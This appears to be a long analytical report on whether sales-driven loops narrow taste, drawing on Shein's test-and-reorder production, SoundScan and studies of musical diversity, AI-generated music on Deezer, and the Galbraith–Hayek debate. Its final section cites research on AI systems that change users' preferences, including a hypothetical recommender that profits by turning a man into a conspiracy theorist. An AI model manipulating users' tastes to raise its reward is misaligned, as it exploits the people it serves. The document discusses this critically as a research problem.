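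Shein may place its first reorder of a dress too soon for returns to influence it. Over 90% of orders arrive within ten business days of dispatch, so many of the first buyers may not have tried the dress on by then. A dress that looks better on screen than on the body could therefore still count as a winner.

### Where exposure enters the sales signal

Exposure can affect the results before the test begins. Shein chooses what to make by predicting what will sell, and those predictions presumably rely on past sales. If the company never makes a style, there will be no sales data to prove its prediction wrong.

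Products don't get equal exposure during the test, because Shein personalises its pages, "with products more likely to appeal to the customer displayed more prominently". If the recommender predicts that a dress will sell well, more people are likely to notice it, and some of its orders are due to its position on the page. After the test, styles that sold well are restocked and can keep selling, while a style that sells out without a reorder stops generating sales data.

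Shein's software calculates when and how much to reorder "based on the sales performance of each product". The description doesn't mention adjusting for how often each product was viewed, although a company with about 4,500 research and development staff could easily do so. As with the two shirts, dividing orders by views would remove only the simplest error.

### Lucky winners

Suppose a firm tests 1,000 styles that shoppers like equally. Each style gets 1,000 views, and each viewer has a 5% chance of buying it. The average style sells 50, but chance makes sales vary, with a standard deviation of about 6.9 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95). The 100 best sellers each sell about 59 or more, and average about 62. If the firm reorders them, chance alone has determined which styles it picked.

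In a second test on equal terms, the winners would sell 50 on average, like the rest. But a firm that has just reordered a style has good reason to promote it. If each winner now gets 2,000 views, it will sell about 100, and the reorder will look like a good decision.

Modest differences in exposure can affect which styles sell best more than luck does. Suppose shoppers still like every style equally, but half the styles get 1,100 views each and the other half get 900. About 95% of the top-selling tenth then come from the half with more views.

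The test is more informative when some styles really are better. If the true chance of a purchase averages 5% across styles, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the top tenth sell about 72 each in the first test and would sell about 64 in a repeat, so nearly two-thirds of their lead over the average is real. Test and reorder can therefore work well as a business method while still promoting many styles that sold well only by chance.

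The firm loses little by backing lucky styles, because they are as good as the ones it dropped. Doing so can still reduce variety, because a rare print may be missing from the 100 winners by chance, just as it can drop out of a generator's training sample. This can happen without a generative model if designers work from the winners.

### Who designs the clothes?

Shein's range contained over 2 million clothing styles at the end of March 2026. Over the previous three months, Shein added an average of about 4,700 new styles a day. At that rate, it would add another 2 million in about 14 months.

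Shein had over 370 in-house designers in June 2026. If they alone designed the new styles, each would have to produce about 13 a day, weekends included. The number is that high partly because Shein counts a T-shirt in three colours as three styles, according to its *Glossary of Technical Terms*.

Many people outside the company also design for it. Shein bought from about 7,500 contract manufacturers in 2025, which may design products themselves, use Shein's designs, or use those of independent designers who work with the company. This could bring in ideas from thousands of sources. But Shein also tells its suppliers which products are popular or likely to become popular, which gives them a reason to make similar ones. Sales data can therefore influence thousands of designers at once, even if they don't use the same generator.

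The chapter's most specific statement about AI in design is that Shein has "AI-powered design capabilities", which apply technology to "pattern development and AI fashion photography". "Pattern development" could mean the print on a fabric or the template for cutting it. The photography changes only how a garment looks on screen. The chapter also mentions an ambition for a "full-stack AI uplift" across the supply chain and a technology platform with AI capabilities. None of this establishes that a generative model proposes designs for Shein's clothes or that the company trains one on its sales. Shein is weak evidence about generative models, although it is good evidence that sales determine production on a huge scale.

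Some of Shein's ideas may come from other companies' designs. Shein acknowledges that it has faced lawsuits and bad publicity over alleged plagiarism. Copying would bring outside designs into Shein's loop, much as reference data does for a generator, but it would not add variety to the market as a whole.

### How many different designs are there?

The number of styles is a poor measure of variety. If each design came in four colours and suppliers made five near-identical versions of each idea, the 4,700 new styles a day would contain 1,175 designs and only 235 distinct ideas. These ratios are invented, and the real ones could be higher or lower.

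Even 235 ideas a day would be a lot by the standards of an older retailer. *A Deep Learning Approach to Heterogeneous Consumer Aesthetics in Fast Fashion* (Rawat, 2024) analysed 31.8 million purchases from H&M in the Netherlands between September 2018 and September 2020. H&M introduced an average of 986 new articles a week, including near-duplicates, compared with more than 1,600 ideas a week in the invented example. Shein's range could therefore contain many near-duplicates and still be unusually varied.

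To find out, someone would have to compare the designs themselves. Rawat's method uses a neural network to represent each product as 64 numbers, calculated from its photograph, description and other attributes. The network was trained on about 8.8 million purchases to give similar numbers to products that appeal to the same people. Researchers could photograph several retailers' ranges each season and use a similar method to calculate whether the ranges were becoming more alike. They would need to compare equal numbers of garments, and to repeat the calculation counting different colours of the same design as one garment.

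Rawat's study uses a model of demand for 2,034 dresses to estimate what H&M would lose by narrowing its range. Removing the least popular 70% of the dresses would reduce profit by only 11% at existing prices. If H&M could also change its prices, it could remove about 30% without losing any profit. The study covers only this retailer and doesn't track variety over time.

Making the dresses more alike would cost far more. When Rawat moved every dress one standard deviation closer to the average design, profit fell by 41.5%. Rawat attributes this to similar dresses competing and forcing prices down. But the average price fell by only 2%, so much of the loss presumably came from lower sales. Consumer surplus, the difference between what the clothes are worth to customers and what they pay, fell by 0.16%.

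In this model, H&M has a strong reason to keep its dresses different from one another but a weak reason to offer so many. That is evidence against the idea that a retailer profits from making everything look the same. But the model leaves out competitors' responses and the possibility that customers come to like what they see more of. If they do, similar dresses might lose the company less.

H&M's sales were also very concentrated. The top 20% of products brought in 80.6% of revenue, and the Gini coefficient was 0.77. In the example of 1,000 equally popular styles, luck alone produces a Gini of only about 0.08. So most of the concentration at H&M must have other causes, such as taste, price, display and how long each product stayed on sale.

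The median article lasted 205 days, and about a quarter lasted less than 90. These figures don't show how long trends last, because a shop can replace one floral dress with another for years. To measure that, researchers would have to follow a print or cut across many garments.

### What people wore before recommenders

The longest record of variety in dress comes from American school yearbooks. In *Image(s)*, forthcoming in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Voth and Yanagizawa-Drott (2027) used AI to compare more than 14 million portraits of students in their final year of high school. They found that conformity was high until the late 1960s and then collapsed. The typical young man in a 1950s portrait wore a suit and tie and had short hair, with no facial hair, glasses or jewellery (Michigan Public, 2024).

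The study's measure of individualism is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a student's style and that of classmates. Boys who all wear the same suit at one school score 0, as do boys who all wear the same denim jacket at another, although the two schools look completely different. The researchers therefore also compared places, and found that differences in style between local areas increased sharply from the 1970s. According to a column on the study at Naked Capitalism, some schools stayed conformist, as did much of the old South, while others embraced individuality.

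These changes happened long before shopping apps, so a rise or fall in variety since Shein appeared would not be enough to show that a sales loop caused it. The existing data also can't show what happened next, because the images described in the *Data Repository for Image(s)*, by Voth and Yanagizawa-Drott, run from 1930 to 2010, two years before Shein's business began.

The same method could work on later photographs, but a yearbook portrait mainly shows hair, face and collar. Students also chose their clothes for a formal picture, under whatever rules the school had, so a boy in a suit in 1955 may have preferred to wear something else. The study is good evidence of how people dressed, which only indirectly shows what they liked.

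### Do small batches help people with unusual tastes?

A firm that produces in small batches can afford to make clothes that few people want. Shein had about 273 million active customers in 2025. If only one in a million would buy a particular dress, that is still 273 people, enough to sell out a first batch of 200. A firm that had to make several thousand of each design couldn't afford to offer it.

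Those 273 people could buy the dress only if they saw it. Suppose 90% of shoppers might buy dress A, the other 10% might buy dress B, and shoppers in each group buy their dress 6% of the times they see it. If each dress gets 1,000 views from random shoppers, A sells 54 and B sells 6, so the firm reorders A and drops B. If the recommender shows each dress only to the people who might want it, each sells 60 per 1,000 views. The same test can therefore lead the firm to drop clothes that suit a minority taste or to discover that taste, depending on who sees the clothes.

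Rawat's results suggest that such groups exist. The best-fitting model divided H&M's customers into two types, and Rawat used it to predict how each type would rank 50 new dresses made by an image generator. The two rankings were nearly unrelated. A dress's places in them differed by 16 on average, about as much as in two random orders. One plain light-blue dress came 6th for one type and last for the other. These are a model's predictions, not people's choices, but they illustrate how different the tastes combined in a single sales total can be.

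Shein says it connects "long-tail demand with supply" (the long tail being products that each sell to few people), and its personalised pages give it a way to do so. It also adapts its app to local tastes in its major markets. The low share of unsold stock shows that small batches work financially, but not whether people with unusual tastes found what they wanted or settled for the closest thing on offer.

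### Does Shein's slowdown show that customers are free to leave?

Shein's growth has slowed sharply, which seems to contradict the idea that it can shape demand as it likes. Its revenue grew by 41.1% in 2023. The table gives later changes by region. The first three columns are calculated from figures in Shein's summary chapter, and the last comes from Yicai Global's *Shein Shares Fall Despite 27% Jump in Third-Quarter Adjusted Net Profit* (2026). Quarterly figures show the change from the same quarter a year earlier.

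| Region | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +11% | −3% | −14% | −9% |
| Europe | +33% | +9% | +2% | −28% |
| Rest of the world | +18% | +15% | +10% | +18% |
| All regions | +21% | +8% | +1% | −6% |

Tariffs explain part of this. Until 2 May 2025, parcels from China worth less than $800 could enter the United States duty-free. After the exemption ended, Shein raised its American prices, and its sales there weakened. The European Union ended a similar exemption for parcels worth up to €150 on 1 July 2026, and Shein's European revenue fell by 28% that quarter.

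But Shein's growth had already halved between 2023 and 2024, before either change. Its growth in Europe then fell from 33% to 9% in 2025, while Europe's exemption was still in force. Shein added about $9.4 billion of revenue in 2023 and $6.6 billion in 2024, so the early slowdown wasn't only the result of measuring the same increase against a larger total.

Accounting may explain some of the rest. When Shein sells its own products, it records the full price as revenue. When an outside merchant sells through its marketplace, it records only its fees, including a commission of generally 10% to 20% of the sale. The marketplace has grown since 2022, so revenue understates how much customers are buying. The number of orders rose 29% in 2024 and 17% in 2025, faster than revenue in both years. Shein also attributes most of the American decline in the third quarter of 2026 to the growing share of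 marketplace orders.

The Irish Examiner's *Shein profits suffer as tariffs and Middle East war hit hard* also mentions growing competition from Temu, another online retailer. Shein expects the Iran war to affect its 2026 revenue by a low single-digit number of percentage points.

The fall in Europe is the clearest sign that customers can buy less when conditions change, but Shein raised its prices and cut its online advertising at the same time. Its marketing costs across all regions fell by 41.5% from a year earlier, Huxiu reports. Some Europeans presumably bought less because the clothes cost more, and others because they saw fewer advertisements. Purchases lost to the advertising cut would be further evidence that exposure affects what people buy, so the decline can support both sides of the argument.

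Shein had 291 million active customers in the third quarter, level with the quarter before, according to iFeng's *希音发布2026年Q3财报* (2026), a Chinese news report. Between 2023 and early 2026, the average customer placed between 3.8 and 4.0 orders a year, with no clear upward trend. We might expect this number to rise if Shein's hold on each customer were getting much stronger, though a steady supply of new customers who order less could hide an increase among existing ones.

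Loyalty to a shop is also different from taste in clothes. A woman who came to like a certain cut because Shein kept showing it to her could buy it from Temu once Shein's prices went up. Shein would have lost a sale but still have shaped her taste. Researchers could look for this effect after the European price rises if they could obtain records of what former Shein customers buy elsewhere. They could compare people who had seen different styles on Shein for reasons unrelated to their tastes, such as random variation in the recommendations, and check whether each group kept choosing the styles it had seen most.

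## What does music show?

Old songs survive, as do the charts of which ones were popular, so researchers can check how the music business reacted when its sales data improved and whether popular songs have become more alike. It is hard to tell whether clothes have become more alike, because most garments disappear after a few seasons.

### When the charts became accurate

The American trade magazine Billboard began publishing record charts in 1940, and for decades it asked shops what was selling. *SoundScan and the consolidation of control in the popular music industry* (McCourt and Rothenbuhler, 1997) describes the faults of this system. Shops ranked records without giving quantities, so first place could mean a lead of one copy or of 100,000. Staff at rock-oriented shops often reported country and R&B sales for the specialist charts but not for the more influential pop charts. Record companies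 also bribed shops. According to the head of one rap label, quoted by The Ringer (2021), the major labels had given away refrigerators and microwaves in return for sales reports.

From 25 May 1991, Billboard based its album chart on barcode scans at the till, collected by a company called SoundScan. The country music journalist Brian Mansfield recalls that the number of country albums on the chart jumped from 20 to 34 in the first week. Garth Brooks's *No Fences* rose from 16th to 4th. Soon afterwards, an album by the rap group N.W.A entered the new chart at number 2. That week it entered the R&B chart, which still relied on shops' reports, at number 50.

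Tastes don't change that much in a week, so these jumps must come mostly from the new way of measuring sales. The old chart was also at its least reliable just before the switch. *The Accidental Chart Revolution* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) explains that SoundScan had signed exclusive contracts with six retail chains, believed to account for up to 24% of American record sales. By January 1991 those chains had stopped reporting to Billboard. Comparing the last old chart with the first new one may therefore exaggerate how wrong the old system usually was.

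### What companies did with the figures

*When Market Information Constitutes Fields* (Anand and Peterson, 2000) argues, using the Billboard chart as a case study, that companies in a competitive industry understand their market through the information that circulates about it. A change in the scope, method or political tone of that information can abruptly change how companies across the industry see it.

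Record companies had been estimating sales from the number of albums they shipped, and could wait months to learn how many the shops would return. In May 1991 the president of MCA Records called SoundScan's price "outrageous" and refused to sign up. By June 1992, MCA and every other major label except EMI were clients.

The data soon influenced decisions outside the labels too. SoundScan gave the ABC Radio Network its figures, so affiliated stations no longer had to call local shops to decide what to play. Twelve major concert promoters bought regional sales figures for top-selling acts. McCourt and Rothenbuhler add that labels could use the data to decide which artists to sign and how much to pay them. Chris Molanphy, a chart historian, told The Ringer that once a label knows Brooks is outselling Mariah Carey, "you promote him accordingly".

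Long before generative AI, strong music sales led to more exposure, which led to more sales. But this loop depended on people being willing to act on the sales data. Danyel Smith, a former editor of Billboard, remembers publicists for rappers with four million sales begging television bookers for an appearance, then losing the slot to a little-known indie band.

### Did better data help unusual music?

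Rap and country benefited from the new chart, while new artists and alternative rock lost the most places. The number of college-oriented albums in the top 200 fell from 18 to 11 in a week. This may be partly because false sales reports had given some newcomers a chance to find an audience under the old system. Labels had persuaded shops to exaggerate the sales of developing acts, and small bands used a place near the bottom of the chart to attract club owners and MTV. A company that replaces such reports with accurate sales data may need to deliberately give new products some exposure.

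Wikipedia's *MRC Data* describes an opposite theory from the industry, that SoundScan helped make alternative music popular by moving it up the charts. This is hard to reconcile with the drop in the first week, but it could be true of a few big sellers. For example, labels used sales figures to persuade radio stations to play Nirvana. Even then, the data followed a success that Nirvana's label, Geffen, hadn't planned. Geffen made too few copies of *Nevermind* because it expected slow sales.

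McCourt and Rothenbuhler argue that SoundScan strengthened the large companies, which could afford the data and use it to keep successful records on the charts longer. As evidence, they counted new entries on three charts between January 1988 and December 1994.

| Chart | New entries per week before SoundScan | New entries per week after SoundScan |
|---|---|---|
| Hot 100 singles | 7.42 | 6.60 |
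| Top country albums | 1.70 | 1.43 |
| Top 200 albums | 9.07 | 8.48 |

The fall on the last chart was too small to be statistically significant. On the other two, fewer newcomers could mean that companies were backing proven acts, but better measurement could produce the same pattern. In 1975, Billboard deducted points from records that had spent ten weeks in the bottom half of the chart, which would remove older records before buyers lost interest in them. In the first week of SoundScan, 34 albums that had dropped off the top 200 came back, compared with at most four in any week of the previous three years. People had presumably been buying these albums all along, so at least part of the slower turnover reflects how long records really sold.

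SoundScan was biased too, because independent record shops made up only 600 of the 10,800 shops it covered, although they sold much of the jazz, blues and alternative rock. McCourt and Rothenbuhler point out that enthusiasts who buy many records a year often set trends. A chart that measures most purchases accurately can therefore still be a poor guide to what people will want next.

### Have songs become more alike?

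The best-known evidence that they have comes from Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*. They analysed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010, covering rock, pop, hip hop, metal and electronic music. For each beat, they recorded which of the 12 notes of the scale were prominent, the loudness, and the timbre (the character of the sound, which depends on things like instruments and recording techniques). They then compared a million beats from each five-year period.

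The combinations of notes barely changed. Their rankings from most to least common have an average correlation of 0.97 between any two years. But musicians moved between these combinations in fewer ways. Serrà and colleagues drew a network that links two combinations whenever one follows the other in a song. Two combinations linked to the same third one became less likely to be linked to each other (a measure of this fell from 0.65 to 0.45), which left fewer routes through the network.

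Timbre became less varied from 1965 onwards, as common sounds became more common and rare ones rarer. But the common sounds often differed between periods, and the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.57. In this report's terms, the timbres on offer both narrowed and changed direction. Recordings also became louder, with the median level rising by 9 decibels, which nearly tripled the signal's amplitude.

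Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015), in *The Evolution of Popular Music*, analysed 17,094 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010 and reached a different conclusion. They sorted the sounds in a 30-second clip of each song into 35 types of timbre and 192 possible chord changes. A program then grouped timbres or chord changes that tended to occur together into 16 "topics", such as loud, energetic guitar. They described each song as a mixture of topics and grouped songs with similar mixtures into 13 styles.

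Mauch and colleagues measured diversity in four ways: the number of songs in the charts each year, the effective number of styles, the effective number of topics, and how much songs differed from the average. The last two changed most. Both fell to a low around 1984, when drum machines and loud guitars dominated, then rose to a peak in the early 2000s as rap and related genres spread. The researchers found no evidence that the charts had become steadily more uniform.

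These results can both be right because the studies measured different things. Suppose ten songs each use an electric guitar half the time and a piano the other half. Later, seven songs use only guitar and three use only piano. The music as a whole has become less varied, since guitar has gone from 50% to 70% of the total. But the songs, which all used to have the same mix, now differ from each other. Serrà and colleagues' measure of timbre would fall, while Mauch and colleagues' measure of how much songs differ would rise.

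The samples also differ, with one study covering a broad range of recordings and the other only hits. *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music* (Parmer and Ahn, 2019) compares the two kinds directly, using the same collection as Serrà and colleagues. Over 50 years, hits became more alike in loudness but not in pitch or rhythm. At any one time, hits were closer to average complexity than randomly chosen songs were. Parmer and Ahn take this as evidence that people most enjoy moderately complex music, but radio stations and labels that avoid unusual songs could have the same effect. Either way, a generator trained only on hits would learn from a narrower range of music than one trained on everything.

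Measuring different acoustic features can also remove the trend. *The evolution of inharmonicity and noisiness in contemporary popular music* (2024) measured how noisy sounds are and how far their overtones depart from the regular spacing that gives a clear pitch. On these measures, timbre had not become more uniform, and popular music varied more than orchestral music. These features did not correlate well with those of Mauch and colleagues, and the paper recommends drawing conclusions only about the features measured, not about "the music".

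| Study | Music | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serrà and colleagues | 464,411 recordings | How often notes, timbres and transitions occur across all recordings | Less varied timbres and transitions, stable combinations of notes |
| Mauch and colleagues | 17,094 US hits | How each song combines chord changes and timbres | Least varied around 1984, most varied in the early 2000s |
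| Parmer and Ahn | US hits and random samples of recordings | Complexity and similarity of songs | Hits no more alike in pitch or rhythm, but more alike in loudness |
| *The evolution of inharmonicity and noisiness in contemporary popular music* | Popular music, compared with orchestral and experimental music | Noisiness and inharmonicity | No narrowing of timbre |

There is good evidence that loudness varies less among hits than it used to, and that some measures of timbre vary less across recordings, but not that songs have become more alike in general.

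These records also allow a rough test of how better sales data affected variety. The diversity that Mauch and colleagues measured kept rising for about a decade after SoundScan made the charts more accurate in 1991. If accurate charts had made the industry more cautious, we might have expected hits to become more alike. SoundScan can't explain all of the rise, since diversity had begun to recover around 1984.

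The switch also makes the musical record harder to interpret. Mauch and colleagues date the largest stylistic change in the 50 years to early 1991 and associate it with the rise of rap. The Hot 100 adopted scanned sales and electronically monitored airplay that November. Music without identifiable chords, which is typical of rap, had been spreading since the late 1980s, so the new method can't have started the trend. But it may have exaggerated the later part of the rise, because it counted rap sales that the old system had missed.

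The datasets used by Serrà, Mauch, and Parmer and Ahn all end around 2010, before streaming became the main way to listen to music and long before anyone could generate a song from a text prompt. They can't show the effects of streaming or generated songs but, like the yearbook portraits, they show that variety can change a great deal without generative AI.

### From counting purchases to counting plays

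According to WNYC's *Commerce Vs. Consumption*, the album chart measured popularity only by purchases for nearly 60 years. Someone who bought an album and played it once counted as much as someone who played it every day. Streaming services record every play and skip, which gives companies far more information about how people use music and gives musicians different incentives.

Spotify counts a play once it has lasted 30 seconds, and a longer play earns no more. An hour of listening is 15 plays of four-minute songs or 20 plays of three-minute songs. An artist whose fans listen for a fixed amount of time can therefore get a third more plays by making three-minute songs instead of four-minute ones. If every artist does this, nobody gains a larger share of plays, but anyone who keeps making longer songs loses share.

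The same rule rewards songs that start quickly. Suppose 1,000 people play a song that has a slow introduction, and 250 skip it within 30 seconds. If an earlier chorus reduced the skips to 200, paid plays would rise from 750 to 800. A recommender that treats skips as dislike would also promote the version with the earlier chorus, even though some people who skipped the original might have loved the rest of it.

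These incentives don't show that streaming has changed songs. If average song length falls, payment rules could be the cause, but so could a change in popular genres or the use of music in short videos. Comparing songs from before and after streaming can't separate these explanations. A better test would compare similar artists in two countries where a service used different minimum play times, and check whether their song lengths began to diverge after the rules diverged.

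Some evidence suggests that producers change the product to suit how it is measured. The Ringer describes labels releasing deluxe editions and 30-song albums to increase their totals now that streams count towards the album chart. The earlier rise in loudness may be similar. Serrà and colleagues suggest that producers were competing to catch customers' attention when their songs were broadcast. People made both changes without a generator, and both could have happened without listeners developing a taste for long albums or loud recordings.

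### Tuning a generator on what listeners choose

A music generator can learn from listeners the same way an image generator learns from merchants. The first large attempt was *MusicRL* (2024), by Cideron and colleagues. It tuned MusicLM, a model that turns text descriptions into music, in three ways.

1. **Automatic scores.** They rewarded the model for matching the text and for good sound quality, using two automatic measures. People preferred the result to the original 83% of the time, leaving out ties.
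2. **Users' choices.** They collected pairs of clips from people using MusicLM, with a record of which clip each person preferred, and fitted a reward model to these choices. People preferred this version to the original 74% of the time.
3. **Both.** They took the model tuned on automatic scores and tuned it further with human feedback. This version beat each of the others more than 62% of the time.

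On the scale used earlier for reward models, an 83% win rate is a lead of about 1.6 points and a 74% win rate is a lead of about 1.0. So the automatic scores seem to have improved the music more than the users' choices did, although the choices added something the scores had missed. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a review, notes that text matching and sound quality explain only part of people's preferences. Cideron and colleagues found that users' preferences correlated strongly with musicality.

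A choice between two clips is better evidence of taste than a stream, because both clips get equal exposure. But it measures a first impression, and people can tire of music they liked at first, as the close listeners did with the orchestral excerpts. A service could use streaming histories to see which songs people return to, so it would learn more from both kinds of data than from either alone.

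Cideron and colleagues show that a company can use listeners' choices to train a generator whose music people prefer. This is one round of the loop, whereas the models of curation predict that variety disappears over many rounds. A win rate also doesn't measure variety. A generator that added the same pleasant piano part to every clip might win most comparisons, and listeners would notice the repetition only after hearing many clips.

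### Half of uploads, but few plays

The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a company press release from October. On the busiest days, these make up more than half of all new tracks. Belfiore (2026) reported in July, in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*, that they had first passed the halfway mark this summer.

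Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of plays on Deezer, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically upload songs and use software to play them repeatedly, hoping to collect royalties. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on the fake plays it detects.

If 85% of the plays are still fraudulent, genuine listening to generated songs makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays on Deezer. The true share could be higher, because 85% is the top of the company's estimate and its detector may miss some generated tracks. The figures leave out songs that musicians made partly with AI. Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits if people see generated music as a serious problem, but this gives it no obvious reason to understate genuine listening.

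Generated music makes up half of uploads but only a few per cent of plays. This gap is weak evidence that listeners avoid it, because new tracks compete with everything already in the catalogue, and most new songs by unknown human musicians probably get few plays too. To judge whether listeners do avoid it, we would need to compare it with songs by unknown human artists uploaded in the same week.

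Deezer also labels generated tracks and excludes them from its algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists. It had removed more than 42 million from recommendations by August 2026. In July it announced that it would delete generated tracks used for fraud, as well as any that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian news report. Deezer's figures therefore show that a huge supply of songs attracts little listening when a service doesn't promote them. The result could be very different on a service that recommended generated tracks like any others.

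### Do people already listen to generated music without knowing?

Other Deezer figures seem to suggest that generated music has spread much further. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully generated track in their playlists. Yet 74% of streaming users surveyed in eight countries thought they had none.

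Someone with hundreds of saved songs can easily have "at least one" that is generated. If one saved song in every thousand were generated, and these songs were scattered at random, 57% of people with 850 saved songs would have at least one. The figure is therefore compatible with generated music making up a tiny part of what people listen to. The two percentages also describe different groups, because the playlists Deezer checked didn't belong to the people in the survey.

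People do seem to be bad at recognising generated music. In an earlier Deezer survey, from November 2025, participants heard two generated songs and one human song, and 97% couldn't tell which was which. Someone who labelled each song by tossing a coin would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so a 3% success rate is worse than guessing. This may be because many people took the generated songs for human ones.

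This makes it important to distinguish disliking how music sounds from disliking where it comes from. In the 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully generated music, while 61% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Deezer plans to let users hide generated tracks from search results before the end of the year. A listener who hides these tracks may still like how they sound when they are unlabelled. A company that trained its generator on plays of labelled tracks could mistake an objection to AI for a dislike of a style.

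Fraud would mislead a generator even more. With 85% of plays fake, raw play counts would overstate genuine demand for generated tracks nearly sevenfold. The next model trained on those counts would learn to make whatever fraudsters uploaded. Shops could once cheat SoundScan in a similar way, by repeatedly scanning the same CD after closing time. SoundScan discarded suspicious sales, much as Deezer now discards suspicious plays.

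Generated songs have not yet changed what most people hear, at least on Deezer, so they have had little chance to change what people like. SoundScan exposed the better-documented part of the loop in music, in which companies use sales figures to decide what to promote. To test whether generated songs would spread if a service promoted them, Deezer could restore them to the recommendations of a random group of listeners. It could then compare how often those listeners finished, saved and replayed generated songs and human songs by equally unknown artists.

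## Is it wrong to shape the tastes one sells to?

A company accused of narrowing taste can answer that people chose what they bought, but this defence is weaker if the company helped create their preferences. Economists argued about this problem decades before recommenders existed, mostly in connection with advertising.

### Galbraith's dependence effect

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argued that rich countries attach too much importance to producing more consumer goods. His argument has four steps.

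1. The case for producing more goods depends on how urgently people want them.
2. A want is urgent only if it is "original with" the person, so nobody had to contrive it for them.
3. In a rich society, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. This happens passively when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively through advertising.
4. We therefore can't assume that satisfying these wants makes people better off.

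Suppose a woman owns four dresses and would like five. Advertising raises the number she would like to eight, and she buys three more, but she is still one short of what she wants. Galbraith concludes that her purchases are weak evidence that she is better off, though he doesn't claim to have proved that she isn't.

Econlib, an economics website, points out that Galbraith wasn't objecting to frivolous goods. He imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, and says we should applaud any effort to find him the goods. But if the man cultivated the demons himself and each purchase stirs them to greater efforts, Galbraith is less sure, and suggests the man might be better off with fewer demons.

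The argument partly fits the shop that retrains on its own sales. Demand for its style was 0.2 before the effect of display and 0.286 after it, so display accounts for 30% of the final demand. But some of that 30% may come from shoppers who already liked the style and hadn't seen it, and Galbraith's doubt applies only to demand the shop created by changing what people want.

### Does Hayek's reply cover a seller that measures its influence?

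The economist Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that production creates wants but denied that this makes them unimportant. He thought our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing other people enjoy things. For example, nobody wanted novels before they existed, and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature, even employing writers to help. Hayek argued that if only unprompted wants mattered, all literature would be worthless.

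The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* applies Galbraith's argument to the iPhone. Apple's Steve Jobs said in 1998 that people often don't know what they want until someone shows it to them. By Galbraith's test, Apple contrived the demand for its phones, yet many people would say the phones improved their lives.

Hayek also denied that a producer can determine what people want. He argued that each seller is only one influence among many, and that customers can still choose between rival offers. Even if each customer faced pressure from only one producer, he expected other people's example to outweigh it. But he conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if producers could deliberately determine what consumers want.

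A seller in 1961 generally couldn't tell which individuals an advertisement had persuaded. An online shop can record each customer's response and adjust what she sees next. Gupta (2026) writes in the newspaper column *AI doesn't force us to buy stuff we don't need* that AI increasingly helps decide which sales pitch is most likely to persuade each person.

A taste can be worth having even if a shop shaped it by measuring what customers buy and adjusting its designs. A good literature teacher also watches how each pupil responds and picks the next book accordingly. Hayek's point that a learned want can still be important therefore holds here too. But unlike a teacher who picks books worth reading, a shop that picks dresses by their sales favours tastes that are good for the customer only to the extent that they also bring in more sales.

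Hayek's claim that sellers can't determine wants depends more on circumstances. If a customer's friends use the same shop, their example may reinforce the shop's influence instead of offsetting it. Competition doesn't remove the influence either. In the earlier example, ten rival shops together still raised demand for the style. Hayek accepted that producers jointly shape the environment in which people form their wants, although no single producer controls it.

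Sellers can also have a large effect without determining anyone's wants. Suppose a personalised feed raises the share of shoppers who buy a dress from 5% to 6%. Among a million shoppers, 10,000 of the 60,000 purchases would be extra. If those came from newly created wants, Galbraith's doubt would apply to a sixth of sales and Hayek's defence to the rest. Hayek's defence therefore applies less well to a seller that measures tastes as its influence on them grows.

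### Which taste should count?

Suppose a customer scores dresses out of 10. When she joins a shop, she gives style B a 7 and style A a 4. The shop shows her mostly A, and two years later she gives A an 8 and B a 5, so she now buys A. If the shop had shown her an equal mix, her taste would have stayed the same and she would have kept buying B.

| Taste used to judge the change | Score for A | Score for B | Is she better off with A? |
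|---|---|---|---|
| Her earlier taste | 4 | 7 | No, by 3 points per dress |
| Her later taste | 8 | 5 | Yes, by 3 points per dress |
| The taste she would endorse if told how it arose | 8 if she endorses the change, 4 if she doesn't | 5 or 7 | It depends on her answer |

The 8 she gives A now is a one-point gain over the 7 she used to give B only if a point means the same to her at both times. Galbraith admitted that comparing a person's states of mind over time is "technically vulnerable".

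Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this problem for AI systems in general. In one of their examples, a woman asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. They write the system's objective as a sum over time:

Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is what the system does, and sₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows. R is the person's score for that step, and θ is the state of mind from which they score it. The person's preferences alone don't determine which θ to use, because the person may favour different actions in different states of mind.

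A system that always uses the earlier taste risks locking the person into it. The shop would keep showing B even if the customer had tired of it for her own reasons. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one, however unhappy he became.

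Judging the shop by her later taste has the opposite problem, because any influence that works then counts as acceptable, and the shop's record looks better the more completely it changes what she likes.

A shop that maximises total sales instead counts each purchase according to the customer's taste at the time, which can also reward influencing that taste. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender that can show a man conspiracy theories. The first one loses the system 100 points because he doesn't want to see it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one earns 100. By the third, the system has gained more than it lost. The numbers are invented, but a shop has the same incentive whenever changing a customer's taste eventually earns more than it costs.

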